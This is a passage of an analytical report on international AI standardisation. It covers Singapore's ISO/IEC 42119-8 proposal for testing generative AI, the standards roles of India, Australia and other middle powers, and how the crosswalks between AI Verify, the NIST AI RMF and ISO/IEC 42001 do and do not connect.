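SC 42's members finished voting on the proposal on 10 June 2025, according to ISS's Serbian catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. If the ballot lasted the usual 12 weeks, it opened around 18 March. The proposal mentions the institutes' February 2025 exercise, so the text was probably finished shortly before the ballot opened.

The project began on 12 September 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, the entry from the German standards body DIN. The entry also places the work in a group that SC 42 shares with the software engineering committee. "AWI" stands for approved work item.

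In June 2026 ISO listed the project at stage 20.00, the start of the preparatory stage, and said that a working group had prepared a draft. DIN still listed it as an approved work item in July. The draft had therefore not yet gone to all SC 42 members as a committee draft.

IMDA and EnterpriseSG's press release of 20 April, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), describes ISO/IEC 42119-8 as a new international standard that Singapore has put forward. It omits the letters "TS" and does not mention that SC 42 had approved the project the year before. News coverage also presented the project as a new proposal. Tao's *Singapore proposes global standard to test generative AI systems to build trust* (2026) called the standard "yet to be confirmed", and Digital Policy Alert's *Infocomm Media Development Authority proposed International standard on quality assessment*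 (2026) gave 20 April as the date of the proposal.

The announcement overstates the project's status, because a Technical Specification carries less authority than an International Standard. It also understates Singapore's progress, because Singapore had already won the project ballot by April 2026, although the members that voted yes approved only the topic, not Singapore's methods.

The attribution of the project to Singapore comes from Singapore's own agencies. The British national body, BSI, posted the full proposal for comment as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, but that page doesn't name a proposer or an editor, and neither do the ISO, German and Serbian entries. The attribution is very likely correct, since the agencies said so at the opening of an SC 42 meeting, in front of the delegates who had voted on the proposal. The proposal's text also draws on exercises Singapore led and software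 it developed.

The project's editor does not appear to have been named publicly, although ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 named one for each new proposal at Versailles. The editor or project leader is likely to be Singaporean, because proposers normally nominate someone to lead the work.

### What the proposal covers

The planned document covers "prompt-based text-to-text" systems, in which a user types a request and the system replies in text. Its examples include chatbots, tools that summarise documents, recommender systems and code generators. It excludes systems that produce images, sound or video. The proposal does not discuss agents, and checking only an agent's written replies would miss much of what it does. Singapore's institute began testing agents with its partners the month after the ballot closed, and IMDA now has a separate kit for them, so Singapore's domestic work has already moved beyond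 the international project.

Within these limits, the proposal covers quality assessment, which it defines to include safety. The document will contain definitions, guidance and requirements that an auditor could in principle check, and will cover how to interpret and record results.

The proposal argues that generative AI creates some new risks, such as false output ("hallucination") and the large-scale spread of toxic content and misinformation. It also argues that generative AI worsens some old ones, such as bias and the disclosure of sensitive data. All of these can arise in the ordinary use of a chatbot. A later section discusses how far such a document could address catastrophic risks.

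Red teaming is one of the two main methods, and the proposal limits it to attacks carried out by writing prompts. It excludes model inversion, which uses a model's responses to reconstruct its training data, and data poisoning, which plants harmful examples in that data. The stated reason is that governments and companies mostly use prompts when they test for safety, while the excluded techniques belong to wider cybersecurity testing. The limit makes the project easier to manage and keeps it close to what Moonshot and the joint tests already did. But a company could follow the document fully without learning whether someone had tampered with its training data.

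Benchmarking, the other method, compares a system's answers with a target set in advance. The proposal presents the two methods as complementary and includes a plan to explain the advantages and limits of each.

The document will specify what testers should cover and how to approach the evaluation, but it sets no numerical minimums, such as how many prompts to use. This is reasonable because a medical chatbot needs more testing than a tool that suggests recipes, and a fixed number could soon be out of date. However, it makes it harder to produce results that people can reproduce and compare, which is one of the project's aims. If one company uses 50 prompts and another uses 5,000, following the same document will not be enough to make their results comparable. The joint tests suggest that the accuracy of automated scoring matters as much as the number of prompts, and the proposal sets no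 minimum for accuracy either.

Singapore also had to show that its project would not duplicate existing work. SC 42 already had two documents on testing and checking AI systems in general, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and ISO/IEC 17847. According to the proposal, both are too broad to explain how to test a chatbot. ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating systems that process human language, is closer in scope, and the new document is to refer to it and concentrate on the gaps. But ISO/IEC 23282 was itself unfinished, so Singapore's project depended partly on a text that other experts were still changing. The proposal also lists India's project on the quality of generative AI output as complementary.

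### What it takes from the AI institutes

The proposal cites the institutes mainly as evidence that its approach is already common practice. Its examples are the joint tests of November 2024 and February 2025, the red teaming guide that Japan's institute released in October 2024, and two open-source tools, Moonshot and Inspect. It cites them to support the general point that institutes usually combine several testing methods.

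The public text does not copy a procedure from any of these sources. It also does not mention AI Verify, the Starter Kit or the Sandbox, the three domestic projects that IMDA and EnterpriseSG say led to the standard. This may be because the proposal and the press release were for different readers. A committee of national bodies would probably find a method that several governments already used more persuasive than one from a single country's toolkit.

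The third joint test took place too late to influence the proposal, but the experts drafting the document could still use the test's results. The working draft is not public, so it is not yet clear whether they have used the lessons about unreliable judges and poor translations.

### The Singapore plenary and training in Southeast Asia

SC 42 held its 17th plenary in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026, its first in Southeast Asia. On the opening day, the joint organisers, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts to attend, which is close to the usual attendance at the committee's plenaries.

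The hosts used the meeting to argue for faster work. *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026) reported Ng's warning that standard-setting could not move "at a glacial pace". Choy Sauw Kook of Enterprise Singapore argued that a standard should be judged by how many organisations adopt it, and that adoption depends on credible testing, certification and accreditation. A later section covers Singapore's accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001.

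The testing project did not visibly speed up after the meeting, since ISO still listed it at stage 20.00 in June. SC 42 meets twice a year, so another plenary was due in autumn 2026. Without public resolutions from either meeting, ISO's catalogue entries remain the best guide to progress.

The side events were partly for Singapore's neighbours in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). IMDA and Enterprise Singapore worked with ANSI, the American body that runs SC 42's secretariat, to arrange an introductory workshop on AI standards for ASEAN member states. ISO organised a second workshop on using the main AI standards in government policy, for national standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries. The AI Verify Foundation held a third event, where one panel discussed standards for the region and another discussed the Sandbox.

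Singapore also leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance and is the lead member for AI in a separate ASEAN group on digital trade standards. These continuing roles give it regular opportunities to recommend SC 42's documents, and perhaps its own testing methods, to governments with fewer specialists.

Training its neighbours could also help Singapore in SC 42, because countries that learned the subject from Singapore might be more willing to supply experts for its proposals. Their governments would still have to join the committee and pay for experts to attend. IMDA and EnterpriseSG describe the workshops as capacity building and give no figures for how many ASEAN experts have since joined the committee's work.

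### How much was the institute's work?

IMDA appears to have led the project. The press release describes it as an extension of IMDA's earlier work and mentions the AI Safety Institute only near the end, as one part of Singapore's wider efforts. Similarly, IMDA's chief executive announced the October 2026 kit for agents, and IMDA consulted the institute along with other government agencies and more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

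The institute mainly contributed practical experience. It led the February 2025 exercise, ran the prompts in all ten languages and wrote the guide that the other institutes used to score the answers. This gave Singapore a method that other governments had tried and helped to improve, which AI Verify alone could not provide. The proposal's argument that red teaming and benchmarking belong together relies on that experience.

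The two contributions cannot be completely separated, because IMDA is responsible for the institute and takes part in its technical work. This arrangement probably helped, because it connected the people running the tests directly to an agency that already worked with Enterprise Singapore on standards. An institute in another country may have equally good researchers but no such connection to its national standards body.

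## What have India and Australia achieved, compared with Japan, Korea and Canada?

India has started several SC 42 projects, and Indian experts have led two others to publication. Australia has mainly held committee posts and hosted a plenary in Sydney. In both countries, the national standards body and its volunteer experts did the work, and much of it began before the country had an AI institute. Japan and South Korea have held more of the editors' posts than either, and a Canadian chaired one of SC 42's main groups until the end of 2024. The AI institutes in these three countries have also had little visible role in the committee.

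### The projects India leads

The Bureau of Indian Standards set up its AI committee, LITD 30, in 2018, the year SC 42 first met. Only members of LITD 30 can contribute to SC 42 for India, according to the bureau's *Compendium on Standardization for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The compendium lists eight Indian-led international projects, some of which began as ideas within LITD 30.

| ISO/IEC number | Subject | Type | Leader's affiliation | Status in mid-2025 |
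|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24668 | Managing big data analytics | International Standard | Data Science Foundation India | Published 2022 |
| 5339 | Guidance for AI applications | International Standard | ABB India | Published 2024 |
| 42119-3 | Verifying and validating AI systems | Technical Specification | Intel India | Late draft |
| 42106 | Different benchmarks for different systems | Technical Report | Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur | Committee draft |
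| 25590 | Quality of generative AI output | International Standard | ABB India | Approved project |
| 25570 | Reliability of AI systems | Technical Specification | Retired from Tata Consultancy Services | Approved project |
| 25569 | De-identifying training data | Technical Specification | Infosys | Approved project |
| 25864 | Resilience of AI systems | Not yet decided | Not named | Preliminary |

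The Versailles resolutions did not settle what would happen to India's proposals on reliability and de-identification. The compendium shows that both became projects, so India won all three of its ballots from that meeting despite other members' objections.

The two published standards are general and don't give testers a way to measure a model. ISO/IEC 24668 describes the processes an organisation needs for big data analytics, and ISO/IEC 5339 describes an AI application from the viewpoints of the people who make it, use it and are affected by it.

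Some of the unfinished projects deal more directly with testing. The reliability project will define metrics and a statistical procedure for applying them. The benchmarking project, ISO/IEC 42106, is about whether testers should use different benchmarks depending on how complex a system is and where people use it. Singapore's project leaves a similar question open, because it sets no minimum amount of testing. But ISO/IEC 42106 will be a Technical Report, so its conclusions will not bind anyone who claims to follow it.

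Five of the eight projects have leaders who work for a company or have retired from one. None of the named leaders comes from a ministry, the Bureau or the IndiaAI Safety Institute.

Many Indian volunteers do less than they promise. A 2024 Bureau of Indian Standards record lists two experts who were contributing to a project on ethical and societal concerns, one from Infosys and one from Tata Consultancy Services. Three others had volunteered, but the Bureau had no update on their work. Some participants were more reliable at domestic meetings. Tata Consultancy Services and STQC, a government testing body, each had someone at all three LITD 30 meetings between April and September 2024, according to Bureau records, and C. Anantaram, the retired scientist who leads the reliability project, also attended all three.

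The Bureau's own staff provide continuity. Garg (2024), then head of its electronics and IT department, had worked on standards there for 30 years. She was also committee manager of SC 7, the software engineering committee, which shares a testing group with SC 42.

### What officials wanted in New Delhi

India hosted SC 42's 15th plenary in April 2025. At the opening, Nidhi Khare, the senior civil servant at the Department of Consumer Affairs, said India was ready for a larger role in global AI standards. The head of the Bureau announced groups that would develop standards for particular sectors. Abhishek Singh, who runs the government's IndiaAI Mission, called for standards for voice and image data because India has so many languages, Construction World reported.

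Singh's request has a practical basis, since many Indians are likely to use AI by speaking to it, and a system that does well on written English may fail on spoken Telugu. The AI institutes also found problems with their automated judges on written Telugu and Hindi.

The request did not quickly become an Indian project in SC 42. Neither the Bureau's 2025 compendium nor the list of work in progress in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) includes a project on voice or image data. A committee appointed by the IT ministry produced the guidelines, a policy framework, in November 2025.

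India also led the plenary's discussion of resilience. In mid-2025 that topic was still a preliminary work item, meaning SC 42's members had not yet voted on it, and it is not on the November list. India may still bring it to a ballot.

### What India has adopted

India has been quicker to adopt SC 42's documents. The November 2025 guidelines list 26 published Indian Standards on AI and big data. By 25 May 2026 there were 32, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Program of Work* (2026). The six additions were:

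- ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing how an AI system affects people and society
- ISO/IEC 42006, on the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems
- ISO/IEC 5259-5, on governing data quality
- ISO/IEC TS 12791, on treating unwanted bias in machine learning
- ISO/IEC TR 24027, on bias in AI systems and AI-aided decisions
- ISO/IEC TR 20226, on the environmental effects of AI systems

All 32 are ISO/IEC texts, and adopting one can be simple. In September 2025 the Bureau of Indian Standards circulated *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2025), a draft identical to the SC 42 specification, and accepted comments until 30 November.

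The government then notified standards in batches. In December, Kumar (2025) reported in *New BIS norms for AI, finance, infra* that one batch of 12 covered AI alongside lifts, electrical machines and optical fibre testing. A notification of 25 February 2026 covered cloud computing, data centres and ethics in the design of AI systems, according to Indian Infrastructure's *India notifies standards for cloud computing, data centres and AI ethics* (2026). None of LITD 30's six new texts has ethics in its title, so the ethics standard may have come from another Bureau committee.

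Adoption gives Indian companies and regulators a national text to cite. Adoption is poor evidence of Indian influence, because only two of the 32 texts, ISO/IEC 24668 and ISO/IEC 5339, are on the Bureau's list of Indian-led projects. The Bureau classifies none of the 32 as a method of test or a safety standard, although it has not classified ten of them.

At a workshop in Noida, the Bureau's head of electronics and IT, Jitender Kumar, also called for an indigenous standard suited to India's economic and cultural diversity, according to Tech Observer's *BIS Holds National Workshop to Draft India's AI, Robotics Standards*. Another official said India has more than 100 standards on AI, big data and robotics. LITD 30 accounts for only 32 of them, and in May 2026 it had no newly approved project of its own.

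India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has issued a voluntary standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems, and has drafted another on recording AI incidents in telecommunications and critical digital infrastructure. The draft could be useful to SC 42, which has a project on incident reporting. However, the Bureau of Indian Standards does not list the Centre as a member of LITD 30, and there is no public sign that the draft has reached SC 42.

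### The IndiaAI Safety Institute's task

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* recommend that the IndiaAI Safety Institute work with government agencies and sector regulators to develop draft standards, with metrics and testing frameworks for each. A draft standard on fairness, for example, might require a lender's AI system to treat similar applicants alike. The metric would define how to measure the difference in treatment, and the testing framework would say which data to use and how to run the test.

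The guidelines give the Bureau and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre a separate role, which is to develop standards for certification and for classifying AI risks, standardise testing procedures, and deal with global standards bodies. The institute would therefore prepare material that the Bureau could take to SC 42. Both the institute and the standards bodies have a role in testing, so they will need to agree on how to divide that work.

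The guidelines propose a separate expert committee on standards for content authentication, which help people tell whether AI made or altered an image or recording. The committee would include people from standards bodies and could present its work to those bodies.

All of this is advisory. The action plan schedules common standards on content authentication, data integrity, fairness and cybersecurity for the "medium term", without giving a year. The guidelines also recommend that the institute represent India in the international network of AI institutes, which India has not joined.

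There is no public evidence that the institute has contributed to SC 42. It is not on LITD 30's membership list, and the three proposals from Versailles date from October 2024, before India had an institute.

However, the people involved are closely connected. LITD 30's chair, Kavita Bhatia of the IT ministry, is also chief operating officer of IndiaAI, the government programme that includes the institute. Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist, still chaired LITD 30 in September 2024, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024). Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, who chaired the committee that wrote the guidelines, is an alternate member of LITD 30.

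These links could give India an arrangement like Singapore's, in which one agency is close to both the tests and the standards work. They also make it harder to tell who did what. The guidelines suggest a "hub-and-spoke" model for the institute, with work spread across partner organisations, so a university could bring the institute's research to LITD 30 under its own name.

### Australia and the Sydney plenary

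Standards Australia's AI committee prepares the country's positions for SC 42. Before the Sydney plenary of 20 to 24 October 2025, its chair, Aurelie Jacquet, said the committee had shaped and influenced international AI standards "since the very beginning" (Standards Australia, 2025). She listed data quality, bias, risk management, testing and certification as areas where Australians had worked with 49 other countries, but neither she nor Standards Australia named a document that Australia had started or a passage it had written.

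The record of posts supports a more modest version of the claim. Australia had one editor's post at Versailles. Australians also help lead the advisory group on AI and sustainability and the group on conformity assessment. The second group matters for a country interested in certification.

Standards Australia expected more than 180 experts in Sydney, about half the number reported for New Delhi. The sponsors were Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, BESydney (which brings conferences to the city) and the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft were on the American mirror committee's list of participants in 2024, so they already had a way to put their views to SC 42. Sponsorship gave them no vote, but it shows that two of the largest sellers of AI services thought the meeting worth paying for, and that the host relied on private money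 to hold it.

Standards Australia has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023. As with India's adoptions, this gives companies a national version of the international text but does not show whether Australians influenced the original. The Australian Government also encourages voluntary good practice through its Guidance for AI Adoption, which sets out six practices for organisations. In *Keep Australians safe*, part of its National AI Plan, the government promises to review such guidance as international norms and certification schemes change.

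### Australia's AI Safety Institute

The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute under the same plan, and it began work in 2026 as part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Its *About us* page lists three goals: to test and analyse new AI models and applications, to help regulators and agencies respond to risks and harms, and to shape how AI is developed, used and governed internationally in Australia's interests. The institute advises regulators, which keep their existing powers.

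The plan distinguishes "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and how a company builds it, from "downstream" harms, which people experience when someone uses the system. The institute is responsible for studying both. It has agreements with frontier AI developers on safety and security, and its technical partners include CSIRO, the national science agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity and signals intelligence.

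Standards could fit the institute's third goal, but its published description does not mention SC 42, ISO or Standards Australia. The government's plan lists participation in global standards development under responsible business practices, separately from the institute's mission. The institute's findings instead reach companies through the National AI Centre, a government body that works with industry and turns the findings into practical guidance.

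Australia ran models in both of the AI institutes' large joint tests in 2025, before its own institute existed. The researchers who took part give the new institute some experience to draw on. The institute has had less than a year to draft or comment on an ISO/IEC text, and there is no public evidence that it has done so.

The plan describes Australia as a "responsible middle-power" that can embed its values in international norms and standards. It also mentions an arrangement with India that supports standards development. Such arrangements do not guarantee support in SC 42, where Australia objected to opening ballots on India's reliability and generative AI proposals.

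### Japan, South Korea and Canada

Japan has a stronger position in SC 42 than Korea or Canada. All three countries gained editors' posts between 2020 and 2024, but only Japan also kept a convenor's post. It filled that post with the group's former secretary, which suggests that Japan had trained a successor. A Canadian held the central post of convenor of the group on foundational standards when it finished ISO/IEC 42001, but Ireland has held that post since 2025.

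Japan's institute has the clearest connection to an SC 42 project, because its red teaming guide helped Singapore argue for testing generative AI.

South Korea had influence in the committee before it had an institute. By October 2024 it already had three editors' posts and a proposal of its own, but Araujo and colleagues did not yet count it among the jurisdictions with an institute.

The Korean and Canadian institutes have each run a smaller test with Singapore. Canada's work on AI judges would be useful to the experts drafting Singapore's specification, who have not yet decided how accurate automated scoring should be. No public record shows the Korean or Canadian institute contributing text to SC 42.

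### How a 2026 study scores standards work

A country can do well in an international assessment of its standards work without leading any of that work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the assessment for a committee of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The countries include Singapore, India, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Canada.

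The study has 22 indicators, each with five tiers from S (the highest) to D. The indicator for standards work depends on five yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the country published national AI standards? Identical copies of international ones count.
2. Is it a participating member of SC 42?
3. Does it have a certification or testing scheme for AI?
4. Has it published, revised or reviewed AI standards since 2024?
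5. Does it have a public plan for AI standardisation?

A country needs five yes answers for Tier S. Tier A requires a yes to the first two questions and any one of the others, and Tier B requires a yes to the first question and any one of the others. One yes is enough for Tier C, unless it is to the fourth question.

Sixteen of the 24 countries reached Tier S or A, which the study treats as having "relatively stable arrangements". That was the highest number for any indicator, tied with the one on monitoring risks. Fourteen countries reached those tiers on a related indicator, taking part in international work, which also counts membership of SC 42, along with joint testing and hosting governance conferences. Only five did so on controlling the deployment of AI, which includes the power to suspend or withdraw a system.

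The study does not add up the tiers or rank the countries, and under its published criteria a high tier for standards proves little about influence. India's adopted texts, its membership of SC 42 and its publications since 2024 are enough for at least Tier A. A country that had never edited an SC 42 document or proposed a project could qualify in the same way. The indicator measures whether a country has a working standards system and does not count committee posts, new projects or use of the country's text abroad.

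### Who has the influence?

The four grades of evidence distinguish the countries better. Hosting distinguishes them least because it is common among them. Middle powers hosted four of the five SC 42 plenaries between April 2024 and April 2026, all except the one in Versailles.

| Country | Plenary hosted, April 2024 to April 2026 | Posts | Projects started | Own text in use abroad | AI institute's known part in SC 42 |
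|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | New Delhi | Two editors' posts (2024) | At least three | No public evidence | None |
| Australia | Sydney | One editor's post (2024), co-convenor of two groups | None identified | No public evidence | None |
| Japan | None | Four editors' posts (2024), convenor on use cases | One proposal in 2024, outcome unclear | No public evidence | Singapore's proposal cites its guide |
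| South Korea | Seoul | Three editors' posts (2024) | One proposal in 2024, outcome unclear | No public evidence | None |
| Canada | None | Two editors' posts (2024), convenor on foundational standards until the end of 2024 | None identified | No public evidence | None |

India has the best evidence of starting projects, and Japan has the best record of holding committee posts. India has come closer than Australia to the highest grade because two Indian-led standards have been published. To earn that grade, India would have to show how much of its original drafts survived and that someone abroad, such as a regulator or testing laboratory, relies on the published standards.

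India, Australia and South Korea were all active in SC 42 before they had an institute, and India's three successful proposals were already before the committee in October 2024. This timing weakens the argument that the institutes give these countries their influence over AI standards. The institutes may have helped later, but they cannot explain posts and projects that came before them.

The backgrounds of the people involved also point to the older system. Companies supplied most of the known leaders of India's projects, and the Bureau decided which experts to nominate. It is hard to divide the credit between them. Shrikant Bhat of ABB India, for instance, leads two of the eight projects, but he needed the Bureau's nomination and other countries' support. The evidence for Australia, Japan, South Korea and Canada is thinner because the public lists of posts usually give an editor's country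 but not their employer. Experts from these countries may be as likely as India's to work for companies, but this can't be confirmed from the lists.

The evidence that the institutes influence standards comes mostly from Singapore, where the institute's tests helped support a successful proposal, and from the citation of Japan's guide. In both cases, a standards body used evidence supplied by an institute. There may be other cases that are not public, because institute staff do not contribute under their institute's name and SC 42 has published little about its meetings since Versailles. An institute employee named as a project leader, or a draft that reproduces an institute's test, would be much stronger evidence, but there is no public example of either from India, Australia, Japan, South Korea or Canada.

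## What do the crosswalks between AI Verify, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 do?

Four published crosswalks connect AI Verify, two NIST documents and ISO/IEC 42001. A company that follows one framework can use them to find the parts of another that cover the same subjects, but completing one framework does not satisfy another. The crosswalks have also brought AI Verify closer to the American and international texts, though there is no public sign that those texts have changed to align more closely with AI Verify.

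### Three different kinds of framework

The checklist in IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* (2025) covers 11 principles, such as transparency, security and fairness. For each principle, it lists outcomes the company should achieve, processes that lead to them, and evidence that would show the company had carried out those processes. For each process, the company answers yes, no or not applicable, and can add an explanation. The original AI Verify software tested fairness, explainability and robustness, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023). A company can do the assessment itself or bring in an outsider.

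The NIST AI RMF describes results that an organisation should achieve. Its four headings are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result in a sentence or two, for example that the organisation documents how much risk it will tolerate. NIST suggests ways to achieve these results but supplies no testing software.

Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 contain its main requirements, which cover matters such as leadership, risk assessment and internal audit. Every organisation that wants a certificate must meet them. Annex A lists 38 controls. An organisation decides which it needs and must justify leaving any out. Annex B gives guidance on each control under the matching number, so A.2.2 and B.2.2 are both about the AI policy.

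| | AI Verify | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | A process, with evidence | An outcome | A requirement or control |
| Main subject | An AI system and the practices around it | How an organisation handles AI risks | An organisation's management system |
| Technical tests | Software included | Suggested methods only | No particular test |
| Who checks | The company or an outside tester | Usually the company | Internal auditors, then an outside auditor |
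| Result | A report | No formal result | A certificate |

For a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, one NIST subcategory calls for evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results. Under AI Verify, which is more detailed, the bank chooses a fairness metric that suits its purpose, then runs software to compare the model's error rates for different groups. The closest guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 covers assessing how a system affects individuals, groups and society. The bank could use its AI Verify results as evidence under the other two frameworks, but those results would not show that it had considered wider effects on its customers or that it had a procedure for assessing the next model.

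### Who made the crosswalks, and how

| Crosswalk | Date | Produced by | What it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify and the NIST AI RMF | October 2023 | IMDA and NIST | NIST's 19 categories with AI Verify items |
| AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001 | June 2024 | AI Verify Foundation | Groups of Annex A controls with AI Verify items |
| AI Verify and NIST's Generative AI Profile | May 2025 | IMDA, in collaboration with NIST | 212 suggested actions with single AI Verify processes |
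| NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 | Undated | Microsoft | NIST's 72 subcategories with ISO clauses and Annex B guidance |

The first crosswalk (NIST, 2023) is dated 12 October 2023, and Singapore announced it the next day. *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*, by the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the method. IMDA and NIST compared the two frameworks down to individual AI Verify items. A NIST category can have many AI Verify items beside it, and the same item can appear under several categories, because the two agencies did not look for one-to-one matches. They left out AI Verify's technical tests because the NIST framework has no equivalent. A company can still use a test result to help meet a NIST outcome, but the crosswalk does not show which outcomes the tests can help with.

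The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* with ISO/IEC 42001 lists all 38 Annex A controls but matches them to AI Verify in groups. All five controls on resources, for example, share one item. The crosswalk leaves out clauses 4 to 10, which contain most of what an organisation must do to become certified.

The third crosswalk, NIST (2025), is the most detailed. It matches each of the 212 actions in NIST's Generative AI Profile to at least one process in AI Verify, which IMDA had just updated to cover generative AI. Some of these processes are very broad. Process 9.10.1, on collecting feedback from outsiders, is matched to 19 NIST actions, so a company could truthfully answer yes to it after doing only a few of those actions.

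The fourth crosswalk connects the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 without AI Verify. Microsoft probably drafted it. The crosswalk names no author, but NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a list of user-submitted mappings, gives Microsoft as the provider. The company was also on the American mirror committee for SC 42 in 2024, and Singapore consulted it when developing AI Verify, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* web page.

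Microsoft's crosswalk is based on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, not the published standard, and it contains some errors. One row labels B.2.2 "Customers", while others correctly call it "AI policy". Another gives B.3.2, which covers roles and responsibilities, the title of a clause about management reviews. NIST checks that the crosswalks on its list represent its own framework accurately, but it does not promise to check how they represent the other document.

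### Do the numbers mean the same thing?

AI Verify appears in both the 2023 NIST crosswalk and the 2024 ISO crosswalk. Readers can use it to link the NIST framework to ISO/IEC 42001 only if its item numbers have the same meaning in both crosswalks.

Most AI Verify item numbers seem to refer to the same items in the NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalks. FPF's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements of the AI Verify Process* (2024) gives the text of the numbered items in the 2023 NIST crosswalk. Items 8.1 to 8.3, for example, are about the quality, origin and lawful use of data, and the ISO crosswalk places them beside the ISO controls on data. The ISO crosswalk also includes items missing from the earlier one, such as 9.6 to 9.8 and 12.7. Singapore seems to have added these to the end of existing sections without renumbering the rest.

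Section 12, "Organisational Considerations", is harder to check. The crosswalk included items 12.1 to 12.6 when NIST and IMDA published it, but FPF's January 2024 document has only "In development" beside each one. AI Verify Foundation's earlier *Complete Process Checklist*, part of the AI Verify software, has 85 checks under the 11 principles and no twelfth section.

The 2025 version of AI Verify indicates what the six items probably were. It also has no section 12, but six passages elsewhere in it closely follow the wording of NIST subcategories from the same six categories that had the unwritten items.

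| Item in 2023 | NIST category beside it | Probable NIST source | Place in 2025 AI Verify | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.1 | Govern 1 | Govern 1.6 | 9.12 | Inventory of AI systems and their resources |
| 12.2 | Map 1 | Map 1.1 | 9.2 | Intended purpose and setting |
| 12.3 | Map 2 | Map 2.3 | 4.10 | Scientific quality of testing |
| 12.4 | Map 5 | Map 5.2 | 9.10 | Feedback from people outside the project |
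| 12.5 | Measure 3 | Measure 3.2 | 4.7 | Tracking risks that are hard to measure |
| 12.6 | Manage 2 | Manage 2.1 | 9.11 | Resources needed and alternatives to AI |

The ISO crosswalk fits this reading. It matches item 12.1 with the controls on resources and item 12.2 with those on the use of AI systems, including intended use. Neither crosswalk includes the text of the items, so this reading is an inference, but 12.1 very likely means the same thing in both. Item 12.7, which the ISO crosswalk matches with AI policy, probably became 9.1 in the 2025 version.

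The older crosswalks do not work with the 2025 checklist because its items are numbered differently. For example, the ISO crosswalk matches the controls on internal organisation with items 9.1, 9.3 and 9.4, among others. Those numbers referred to responsibilities, access rights and independent oversight in the older checklist, but they refer to AI policy, suppliers and switching systems off in the 2025 version.

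### From NIST to ISO by way of AI Verify

Suppose a company has done the work under NIST's Govern 1, which covers policies, processes and practices for managing AI risks. It wants to know which ISO/IEC 42001 controls relate to this work, and has only the two AI Verify crosswalks.

The 2023 crosswalk lists 17 AI Verify items, including 12.1, beside Govern 1, the NIST category on policies. The ISO crosswalk matches 12.1 with A.4, the controls on resources such as data, tools, computing power and staff. A company that uses the two crosswalks to get from the NIST framework to the ISO standard can therefore start with policies and end up at resources.

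ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI policy in A.2. The ISO crosswalk matches A.2 only with AI Verify item 12.7, which does not appear in the 2023 NIST crosswalk, so the company cannot reach the policy controls from Govern 1 or any other NIST category. It cannot reach A.10, on suppliers and customers, either, even though NIST has a category on third-party software and data.

NIST's copy of the Microsoft crosswalk maps Govern 1 better. It matches Govern 1.1, on legal requirements, and Govern 1.2, on making trustworthy AI part of the organisation's policies, with the ISO guidance on AI policy, and Govern 1.6, on keeping an inventory of AI systems, with the guidance on resources. Govern 1 therefore does link to resources, but only through one of its seven subcategories. Because the company went through 12.1, it kept only this minor link and lost the main link, to AI policy.

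Following all 17 items doesn't help much. The next table compares the groups of controls the company would reach through AI Verify with those in the direct crosswalk.

| Group of ISO controls | Reached from Govern 1 through AI Verify | Matched with Govern 1 directly |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 AI policy | No | Yes |
| A.3 Internal organisation | No | No |
| A.4 Resources | Yes | Yes |
| A.5 Impact assessment | Yes | Only through a main clause |
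| A.6 AI system life cycle | Yes | Yes |
| A.7 Data | Yes | No |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | Yes | No |
| A.9 Use of AI systems | No | Yes |
| A.10 Suppliers and customers | No | Yes |

The direct crosswalk also depends on judgement, so the route through AI Verify is not always wrong where the columns differ. But a method that cannot connect a NIST category on policies with an ISO control on policies is unreliable.

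The route can also produce a false connection. NIST's Govern 3 is about diversity and inclusion in the workforce. The 2023 crosswalk matches it with several AI Verify items, including 6.1, on the quality of the data used to build a system. This makes some sense, because a more varied team might notice groups missing from the data. The ISO crosswalk reasonably matches 6.1 with A.7, which includes controls on acquiring and preparing data. A reader who combines the two matches could conclude that a company's work on workforce diversity helps it meet ISO's controls on data preparation. The direct crosswalk matches Govern 3 with staffing and effects on people, among other things, but not with any data controls.

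The reason is that a match only records an overlap. If A overlaps with B, and B overlaps with C, A and C may still have nothing in common:

A ∩ B ≠ ∅ and B ∩ C ≠ ∅ do not imply A ∩ C ≠ ∅.

Chaining matches would be safe if the second item in each match fully contained the first, because A ⊆ B and B ⊆ C imply A ⊆ C. None of the four crosswalks marks which matches meet this condition. The different levels of detail make the problem worse, since a category as broad as Govern 1 overlaps with many items.

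A company that needs to move from the NIST framework to ISO/IEC 42001 should start with the direct crosswalk between them and check the published standard. The AI Verify crosswalks can help it find documents it already has.

### What a match establishes

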